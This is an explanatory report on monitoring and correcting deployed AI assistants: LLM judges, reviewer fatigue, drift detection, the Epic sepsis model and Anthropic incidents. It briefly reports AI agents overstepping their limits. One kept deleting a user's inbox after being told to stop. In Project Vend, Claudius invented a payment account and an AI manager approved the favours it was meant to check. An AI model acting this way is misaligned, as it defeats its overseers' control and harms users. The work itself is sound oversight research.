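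A 0 on the purpose item is an example of a more common failure. Reviewers grade 1,000 random conversations and find this failure in 40, or 4.0 percent. The judge finds it in 50 of the same 1,000, so its rate is one percentage point too high. The judge also finds it in 4.7 percent of the other 99,000, and subtracting the extra point gives an estimated failure rate of 3.7 percent.

In general,

estimate = λ × judge's rate on the rest + (human rate on the sample − λ × judge's rate on the sample)

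where λ sets how much weight the judge gets. It was 1 in the example, and at 0 the formula ignores the judge and returns the human figure. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even when the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as the human grades alone. If the judge's 50 failures include 36 of the reviewers' 40, the margin of error in the example shrinks from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.8.

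Skipping the correction can lead to wrong conclusions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, tested it on several real datasets. In every one, a confidence interval based on uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value.

How much human work this saves depends on how well the judge predicts the reviewers' grades. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for estimating averages: the number of human grades needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in those grades that the predictions explain. In the example, R² is about 0.63, so the judge would save the reviewers well over half their work. For the serious failures in the table, R² is about 0.07 because most of the flags are false, so the judge would save them very little work.

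With failures that rare, the judge is more useful for choosing what people read. If reviewers read 500 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, they would find about 41 bad ones. If they read 500 unflagged conversations, they would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding any of the ten bad ones the judge missed. The agency could test for misses by adding rewritten versions of known failures to the judge's queue, but this would only measure how well the judge catches failures that someone has already recognised.

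Both corrections also depend on the human grade being correct. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study applied three different standards to the same responses, and no formula would have shown which standard the judge should match.

### Whether a judge can supply sense that the assistant lacks

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, gave the name *law of requisite variety* to the argument that a simple overseer can't control a complicated system. He summarized it by saying that only variety can destroy variety. Suppose a regulator faces 12 kinds of disturbance and has 3 possible responses. At least 4 disturbances must then get the same response. If the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, there will be at least 4 outcomes, whatever the regulator chooses. In general there are at least *d*/*r* outcomes for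 *d* disturbances and *r* responses, so a regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances to keep to a single good outcome.

The ordering agent is a small example of the problem. People confirmed 30 recurring kinds of fault, and half were in areas for which the judge's rubric had no category. The model could describe many of these faults, but the rubric had no place to record them.

The usual reply is that recognising a bad action can be easier than choosing a good one. Most people can tell when a soup is too salty, even if they can't cook. Ashby's argument also assumes that one response can't serve for several disturbances, but in oversight one often does. Passing someone to a human adviser is a decent response to a pay cut, an eviction notice or a bereavement, and the judge doesn't have to know what the adviser will say. Somebody still needs the variety, but it can be the adviser,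 who handles far fewer cases.

This reply seems right when the fault is visible in the transcript. It is weaker for omissions, such as the question the assistant never asked the man. The rubric's purpose item helps a lot with these, but the judge is then applying an adviser's good sense to conversations the adviser has no time to read.

A second model helps less than one might hope with failures that nobody has described yet, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one specialised grading model made on a set of medical conversations. Three general language models repeated its wrong grade 55.8 percent of the time, compared with the 27.5 percent expected if their errors were independent. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked labels that other models had produced, and 26 percent of the invalid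 labels got past all 14. Those were older models, but newer ones can also miss the same errors, and an overseer who polls them may mistake a shared error for confirmation.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, object more generally that no set of rules can capture good judgment, a view they share with Smith. If anyone could write it down, they argue, engineers could put it into the original system and would probably have done so. Their main example is military targeting, where a system may correctly identify an enemy combatant but miss a reason not to shoot. They do accept that a machine may sometimes be the right overseer, since it doesn't get tired or distracted.

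The step about engineers is doubtful. Developers leave out many things they could include, because of cost or speed or because nobody thought of them. A judge can also use information that the assistant didn't have, such as the rest of the conversation. And language models learn from examples as well as instructions, so they might still learn an ability that is hard to write down. A small shop in San Francisco provides some evidence about whether they have learned enough of it.

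### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they enjoyed trying to trick it.

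Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would bear the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told people to send payments to an account it had invented. When an employee questioned a 25 percent staff discount in a shop where 99 percent of the customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point. It announced a plan to get rid of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

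For the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools, including a display of what each item had cost. It also appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, and its rules required Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions.

The manager, Cash, monitored discounts and giveaways, cutting the first by about 80 percent and the second by half. But it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price instead of part of it. On some nights the two agents talked until morning about "eternal transcendence". When an engineer proposed setting a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January, both agents were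 enthusiastic, and a staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

The shop did start to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of its chief executive, Cash. According to Anthropic, Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which is unsurprising since both agents ran on the same model. Forcing Claudius to follow a procedure helped more. It had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, also worked out better than Cash, probably because it had a separate job.

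Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the prompts and the management at around the same time, and the customers were getting tired of haggling, so the experiment can't isolate the manager's effect. It also covered only one shop, run by models that are now well out of date. Anthropic later lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to an account in To Vima, Claudius gave away almost all its stock there within days, including a PlayStation 5, while the journalists staged a boardroom coup against Cash.

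To be useful, Cash only had to recognise a bad deal, which should have been easier than running the shop better than Claudius. Anthropic suspects that training both agents to be helpful led them to act like a friend who wants to be nice. A manager with the same inclination as the employee will approve the employee's favours. A judge for the benefits assistant could make the same mistake by giving a high grade to a friendly reply that does exactly what the man asked.

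### What happens to human reviewers

If a second model has the same blind spots as the first, a person is the obvious alternative. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human supervision is less of a safeguard than policymakers assume, because supervising AI erodes the abilities people need to do it. Their position paper reviews other people's research, and the evidence is stronger for some of its points than for others.

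The best-established problem is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related problem is anchoring, where someone who sees the system's verdict before forming their own is more likely to agree with it. Fatigue makes both worse, as users who are repeatedly asked for permission learn to click "approve". An agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so reviewers take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

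Operators lose skill more slowly than they lose attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", in which a machine takes over the routine work and the operator loses practice but must still handle the hardest cases. Unlike the Tempe operator, whose attention lapsed, an operator who has lost the skill can be fully alert and still not know what to do. For AI agents, much of the evidence comes from short studies and users' own reports. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the finding is preliminary, and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent.

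They also worry that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's approvals may train the system to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking. This is plausible because flattery can raise ratings, but they present it as a possible feedback loop that nobody has yet fully shown.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a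 commercial interest in these results.

Anthropic also tested an automatic classifier, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it, on the commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89.0 percent, and its block rate didn't fall in longer sessions. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so people with a real database at stake might do better. The announcement also doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands, and the base-rate example shows how much that could matter. But the result supports the view that recognising a bad action can be easier than choosing a good one, at least for a narrow question such as whether a command destroys something. The classifier also gets information suited to that question, such as whether a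 folder contains unsaved work, whereas Seymour Cash was given a much vaguer task.

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, two of which would be easy for the agency to adopt. Reviewers could grade a conversation before they see the judge's verdict, which prevents anchoring, and advisers could answer some questions without the assistant to keep in practice. The agency should also mix unflagged conversations into the reviewers' queue. Eleven out of twelve flags in the invented case are false, so reviewers who know a conversation was flagged would soon learn to expect a false alarm.

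Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. But they reply that a tired reviewer won't read them, and that an explanation can persuade someone to accept a mistake.

### Review before, during and after an action

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners supervise agents by setting limits in advance, following the work as it happens and checking the results. How closely they supervise varies with the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have.

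Only review before an action can prevent all of the harm, but the person deciding may not understand the proposal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and their users' files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

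Rules set in advance could spare people these decisions. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began.

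The people who were asked to approve every action blocked 60 percent of the unrequested ones, and those with the model's help blocked 54 percent. Those who wrote their own rules blocked only about 40 percent. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps they trusted a system they had set up themselves, though Yan didn't test why. The groups were small, some people in the last group weren't randomly assigned, and a few of the "unrequested" actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, may have seemed helpful.

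The result for the model's group matters more for the agency. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people still approved 46 percent of them. A judge's sensitivity is therefore only an upper limit on what the whole arrangement will catch.

People seem to review an AI's work better when they are shown a larger piece of it that is easier to compare with what they wanted. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Unlike most single commands, a plan describes the purpose of the work, though users may also reject more plans because plans are wrong more often.

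Reviewing an agent while it works suits people who know it well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rises with experience from about 20 percent to over 40 percent, and interruptions rise from 5 percent to about 9 percent. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Mitchell and colleagues, since these users still pay attention but now watch for trouble instead of checking every step.

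A fall in interruptions is harder to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The simplest explanation is that the agent improved, but complacency would also reduce interventions. Watching an agent also achieves nothing if it doesn't stop when told. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

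A reviewer who reads a conversation afterwards has the full transcript, more time and sometimes the outcome, but can usually help only the next person. The assistant replies in seconds, so no human could check 100,000 replies a day before people see them. But the reply didn't close the man's claim. He still had to send in the form, and he wasn't moving until Friday. If the judge flagged his conversation that evening and an adviser read it the next morning, the agency could phone him before it processed the closure, which takes six weeks to undo.

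## Detecting change and deciding when to act

An adviser can put one conversation right by phoning the man the next morning. But the assistant could get worse over the following months, and reviewers who judge conversations one at a time could easily miss an increase in bad ones. Engineers use the word *drift* for a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or setting that makes earlier test results unreliable. To detect it, the agency has to compare new evidence with old. It should also decide beforehand how large a difference would make it act.

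### Where drift comes from

Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the questions change but the right answers don't. If a large factory closes, the invented assistant will get more questions about redundancy, which it may answer badly. In *concept shift*, people ask the same questions but the right answers change. If the government lengthened the wait for reopening a claim from six weeks to eight, an assistant with the old rulebook would give the wrong wait every time, and nothing in the questions would look unusual.

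The system itself can also change when the developer updates the model or an engineer alters the servers it runs on. People can also change how they use it. For example, advisers who once corrected the assistant's draft letters may start sending them unread.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives hospital examples of all these. A routine update to the records software can redefine a variable that a model relies on. Statins made older predictions of heart disease inaccurate. After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may come in for tests. Radiologists who relied too much on software to read mammograms became worse at spotting disease themselves.

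It helps to know which kind of change has happened, because the remedies differ. Retraining a model on recent patients may help when the patients have changed, but it won't repair a faulty server.

### Comparing inputs

The easiest check is to compare what people ask now with what they asked when the agency last tested the assistant. Software could sort the conversations by topic for this comparison.

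| Topic | When last tested | This week | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 40% | 34% | 6 |
| Disability | 25% | 24% | 1 |
| Unemployment | 15% | 23% | 8 |
| Other | 20% | 19% | 1 |

The *total variation distance* between the two weeks is half the sum of the differences:

distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of topic *i* in the two periods. The differences add up to 16 points, so the distance is 8 percent, meaning that 8 percent of this week's conversations would have to switch topic to restore the old mix. To decide whether that is a lot, the agency could look at how much the mix changed from week to week over the past year, and investigate when the distance is larger than that. An ordinary significance test would be little use, because with 100,000 conversations a day almost any difference is significant.

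This check needs no grades, so it can run every night. But according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026), indirect monitoring can miss the drift that matters, while direct monitoring needs correct answers that hospitals may not have. American and European regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their models but don't specify a method. In the invented case, the topic mix would show the factory closure but not the change from six weeks to eight.

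### A chart for slow deterioration

The agency has to track grades to notice that answers are getting worse. Suppose reviewers grade 1,000 random conversations a day and normally find about 40 in which the assistant ignored a relevant fact, such as a pay cut. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about six. An alarm set at 59 would seldom go off by accident, but it would take about nine days on average to detect a lasting rise in the usual count to 50.

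A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is faster because it adds up small excesses from one day to the next:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's count and *μ* is the usual count, 40. The allowance *k* is normally half the rise the agency wants to detect, so for a rise of 10 it is 5. Each day the chart adds the count minus 45 to the running total *S*, which never falls below zero. The agency investigates when *S* goes above a limit, here 20.

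| Day | Bad conversations | Count minus 45 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 49 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 51 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 47 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 52 | 7 | 19 |
| 7 | 48 | 3 | 22 |

The chart passes its limit on day 7, though no single day had more than 52 bad conversations. With these settings, it would take about five days on average to detect a lasting rise to 50, and it would raise a false alarm less than once a year. A lower limit would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

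If a judge model supplies the counts, an update to the judge can change them even when the assistant hasn't changed. The agency could check for this by having the judge regrade the same set of old conversations every week.

### Tests that people can check every day

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. More often sounds better, but with an ordinary statistical test it creates false alarms. A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the agency runs one on each of 30 independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is

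1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

So an agency that checked its dashboard every morning would have a 79 percent chance of finding a "significant" deterioration within a month, even if the assistant stayed the same. If each day's test reused all the earlier data, the results would overlap and the figure would be lower, but it would still rise with every check. Dividing the 5 percent among the 30 days would fix this, but only if the agency planned to stop after 30 days.

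A better solution treats the test as a bet. The agency starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the failure rate has risen from 4 to 5 percent. Each bad conversation multiplies its money by 0.05/0.04, or 1.25, and each good one multiplies it by 0.95/0.96, or about 0.99. If the true rate is still 4 percent, the agency can't expect to gain anything:

0.04 × 1.25 + 0.96 × (0.95/0.96) = 1

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that money in a fair bet like this has at most a 1 in *c* chance of ever reaching *c* times its starting value. So if the agency raises the alarm at $20, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, whether it checks once a year or after every conversation.

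A day with 50 bad conversations in 1,000 multiplies the money by about 3.4, so an alarm would come on the third such day. But an ordinary day with 40 reduces the money to about a third. After ten ordinary days the agency would have roughly a thousandth of a cent left, and would need twelve bad days to reach $20. One remedy, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, is to start a new $1 bet at every step and add up their values. It detects a late change faster, but it controls only the average time until a false alarm.

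*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets of this kind to distinguish types of drift. It measures the error of each of a model's predictions and ranks it among earlier errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and nobody can profit by betting on the next one. A parallel bet uses only the inputs. When it detects a change in them, WATCH gives more weight to older cases that resemble the new ones and continues monitoring.

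Their example is a model that predicts *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, reweighting corrects for the change and no alarm is needed. If the new patients are much older than any in the training data, reweighting fails and both bets win. If a new microbe makes children very ill, only the bet on errors wins, which points to concept shift.

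In tests on three datasets, WATCH detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked errors directly and had the same 1 percent limit on false alarms. An unweighted version was about as fast, so the benefit of reweighting is avoiding needless alarms. The first four versions of the paper omitted a condition that its main theorem needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that it does not affect the experiments.

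WATCH would be hard to apply directly to the benefits assistant. The researchers tested it on small networks that predict numbers or labels, mostly with changes they had introduced themselves. It also needs the correct answer to each case soon after the prediction, and the agency has those only for the conversations its reviewers grade.

### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Charts and bets need failures to count, and the worst harms may not have happened yet. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and in none of them did the assistant tell someone to ignore an eviction notice. The rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

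*p* = 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, after 3,000 clean reviews the agency can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, which for the invented assistant could mean 100 such conversations a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, reviewers would need 300,000 clean reviews, or 300 days of work at 1,000 a day.

Even the 0.1 percent limit holds only if reviewers recognise the failure every time. If they noticed only half the cases, the limit would double to 0.2 percent. After a major update, the old clean reviews are weak evidence about the new version, so the count has to start again. For rare and serious harms, the agency can't rely on a clean record and will need to be ready to act on a single case.

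### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health records software, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis, or 67 percent. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could help most.

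The researchers also measured the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

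In a statement in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold with fewer false positives would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have interrupted them less often, but it couldn't have caught more patients with sepsis, and the model was already missing two-thirds of those patients.

None of this shows drift, because the model may have performed this badly at Michigan from its first day. In that case, a CUSUM chart that used those months as its baseline would have stayed flat. An overseer has to check that a system is good enough before watching for changes.

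In April 2020 the hospital turned the model off because it was raising spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, attribute the drift to COVID-19, which had changed the patients and, with them, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now easily have another cause.

The change extended beyond Michigan. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that daily alerts rose by 43 percent during the first wave. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and had 35 percent fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker. At Michigan, nurses noticed the change first and reported more alerts than they could cope with, which led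 the hospital to pause the model. A daily count of alerts would have shown the same change, even if nobody knew which alerts were correct.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems.

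| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, per visit | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, when the alert catches 60% of cases | 7 to 14% | 13 to 26% |

Version 2 did better at every site, but staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

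The result also depends on what counts as a prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when scored once per hospital stay, but 0.62 when each prediction is scored separately. Scored the second way, the model produced about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses deal with individual alerts, so the per-prediction results are closer to their experience of using the model.

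According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

Even a hospital that checks a model continuously can misread the results, because doctors act on useful predictions and so change the outcomes. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that this bias grows as a model gets better at preventing harm. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can stay accurate while it harms patients. If doctors withhold treatment from patients predicted to do badly, those patients will do badly and the prediction will look right.

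A hospital could get an unbiased measurement by hiding the predictions for some randomly chosen patients. But once doctors depend on a model, hiding its predictions could put those patients at risk. The invented agency could run a similar experiment more easily, by sending a few randomly chosen people straight to a human adviser and comparing the outcomes of their claims with everyone else's.

### Three faults at Anthropic

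The sepsis model's software stayed the same while the patients changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case from August 2025 in which the software changed. The systems that run its Claude models had three overlapping faults.

| Fault | What users could notice | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, often several in a row | 5 August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
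| A misconfiguration made unlikely words or characters too probable | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New code for choosing words exposed a bug in a compiler | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time | 25–26 August | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks into the first fault, and deployed the first fix for that fault 30 days after it began.

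The routing fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent two days later. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change. About 30 percent of the people using its coding agent in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

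Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the test scores were noisy. The routing fault would have been especially hard to see. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of a 1,000-question test right, but only 70 percent on the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of the questions go to those servers, its overall score falls by 0.08 points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Even if 16 percent go there, the score falls by only 1.6 points. Comparing the two groups of servers directly would reveal the ten-point gap much sooner.

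Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

An earlier workaround had also hidden one of the faults. Engineers added it in December 2024 for a related problem and removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed the deeper bug in the compiler.

Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users. The invented agency can't inspect its developer's servers, but it could ask the live assistant the same few hundred questions every day. It could also mark on its charts every known change to the model, the instructions and the rulebook, so that a jump in complaints would appear next to any change made that day.

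### Deciding when to act

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, and the agency still has to choose between acting now and waiting for better evidence. As a rough rule, it should act when

*p* × *L* > *C*

The agency should act once *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, where *p* is the probability that the problem is real, *L* is the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of acting.

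Suppose the CUSUM chart passes its limit soon after an update, and the agency suspects that conversations like the man's have doubled from 50 to 100 a day. Confirming this would take a week, and if the agency is right, there would be 350 extra cases in that time. If one person in five followed the advice, 70 more people would be harmed. Sending everyone who wants to end a claim to a human adviser for that week would cost $20,000.

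| What each person loses | Harm per person | Total harm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, because the agency can repay the support | $150 | $10,500 | Never: acting costs more |
| Six weeks of support | $1,500 | $105,000 | 19% |
| Their home | $15,000 | $1,050,000 | 1.9% |

When people could lose their homes, the agency should act even on a suspicion that it thinks is probably wrong. The harm is larger, and waiting is less useful because the harm can't be reversed. If the agency can repay people, it can wait a week, learn more and still undo most of the damage. But evidence that arrives after an eviction comes too late for the person evicted. If the agency acts early and the alarm proves false, it can cancel the extra adviser calls right away.

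Acting can also do irreversible harm. Switching the assistant off would deprive 100,000 people a day of a source of advice, and some would miss deadlines. The agency has to weigh this harm when deciding whether to act, which is a good reason to have milder options ready.

These figures are guesses, and the formula makes them look more exact than they are. The agency can test whether this matters by trying a low and a high guess for each figure. If the decision changes, it knows which guess to investigate; otherwise, it doesn't need better figures.

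It should do this before an alarm, because people who are busy or fond of a product can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result as noise. Shankar and colleagues saw some practitioners relax their criteria after seeing the model's output. A first set of thresholds for the invented agency might look like this.

| Signal | Threshold | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Topic mix | Distance above last year's largest weekly change | Review 200 conversations on the topic that grew |
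| Replies that ignore a relevant fact | CUSUM above 20 | Compare model versions, and send people ending claims to an adviser |
| Daily test questions | Any new error about a deadline or repayment | Check the rulebook and recent updates the same day |
| Someone loses a home after following bad advice | One confirmed case | Restrict that kind of advice at once |

The agency also has to limit the number of alarms. If it ran 40 charts and each raised a false alarm every two years, staff would investigate 20 false alarms a year and might start to ignore alarms. It would do better to keep a few charts for the failures that matter most. It would also do well to write down what evidence would justify ending each precaution, because otherwise staff could still be taking the extra calls long after the fault had gone.

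## Correcting a system that is already in use

Sending people who want to end a claim to a human adviser protects them for a while, but the invented assistant would still give the same bad advice if the agency let it answer them. To change that, the agency could do anything from adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions to switching it off for good. The quickest corrections usually leave the cause in place. Slower ones come closer to removing it, but they change more of the system and are more likely to break something.

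### Corrections from light to heavy

The times in this table are rough estimates for a chat assistant.

| Correction | How fast it works | What it leaves unfixed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | Minutes to hours | The model's underlying tendency, which may return in long or unusual conversations | Replies on other subjects that the new wording also affects |
| Output filter | Hours to days | Bad replies that don't match the filter's rules | Harmless replies that do match them |
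| Narrower permitted use | Hours | The same fault in the uses that remain | Service for people who relied on the excluded use |
| Required human approval | Hours if staff are free, weeks if not | Mistakes that a tired reviewer approves | Speed, and the reviewers' attention |
| Rollback | Hours to a day or so | Faults that the earlier version already had | Improvements made since then, and links to other software |
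| Retraining | Weeks to months | Situations missing from the new training data | Abilities that used to work |
| Suspension | Minutes | The cause | Everything that depends on the system |
| Withdrawal | Minutes to switch off, months to replace | People's need for the service | The same things as suspension, permanently |

The agency doesn't have to try these in order. If people were losing their homes, it could immediately suspend advice on ending claims and spend the next two months retraining the model.

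Suppose 400 people a day ask the assistant about ending a claim, including the 50 whose cases resemble the man's. When someone gives money as a reason, a new instruction could have the assistant ask whether their income has changed. A filter could block replies that explain how to close a claim without mentioning the six-week wait to reopen it. But a filter can't ask the man about his pay, so he would only get a safer answer about how to close his claim, which is the wrong question for him to be asking.

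Narrowing the permitted use would mean giving all 400 people the advisers' phone number instead of an answer. If an adviser had to approve each reply first, at two minutes per reply, the work would keep two advisers busy all day. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for coding agents, where changes and deletions wait in a queue until a person approves them. Such a queue would have saved the tests that Chang's hypothetical agent deleted, if the person had noticed that the files were tests.

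Rollback is harder than it sounds because a deployed assistant is more than a model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating it as a recovery procedure that engineers test beforehand. They may have to restore the old settings, the matching versions of connected tools and the rules for routing requests. If an update changed the format of the system's stored memory, they may also need to convert it back. But some changes should be kept. For example, if the wait to reopen a claim had risen from six weeks to eight since the last version, restoring the old rulebook with the old model would make the assistant tell people six weeks again.

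When an agent makes a mistake, engineers may have to reverse its actions as well as roll back its software. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) combines saved checkpoints, which return the agent to its state before the mistake, with "compensation actions", which then undo the consequences as far as possible, for example by cancelling an order. Some actions, such as sending a private document to a stranger, can't be undone, so developers need to identify them in advance and control them more strictly.

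Retraining is the usual way to change a model's tendencies, though it doesn't always mean starting from scratch. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) list less demanding methods, such as training briefly on new examples or "unlearning" particular material, but they say much work remains, especially for systems with many interacting parts.

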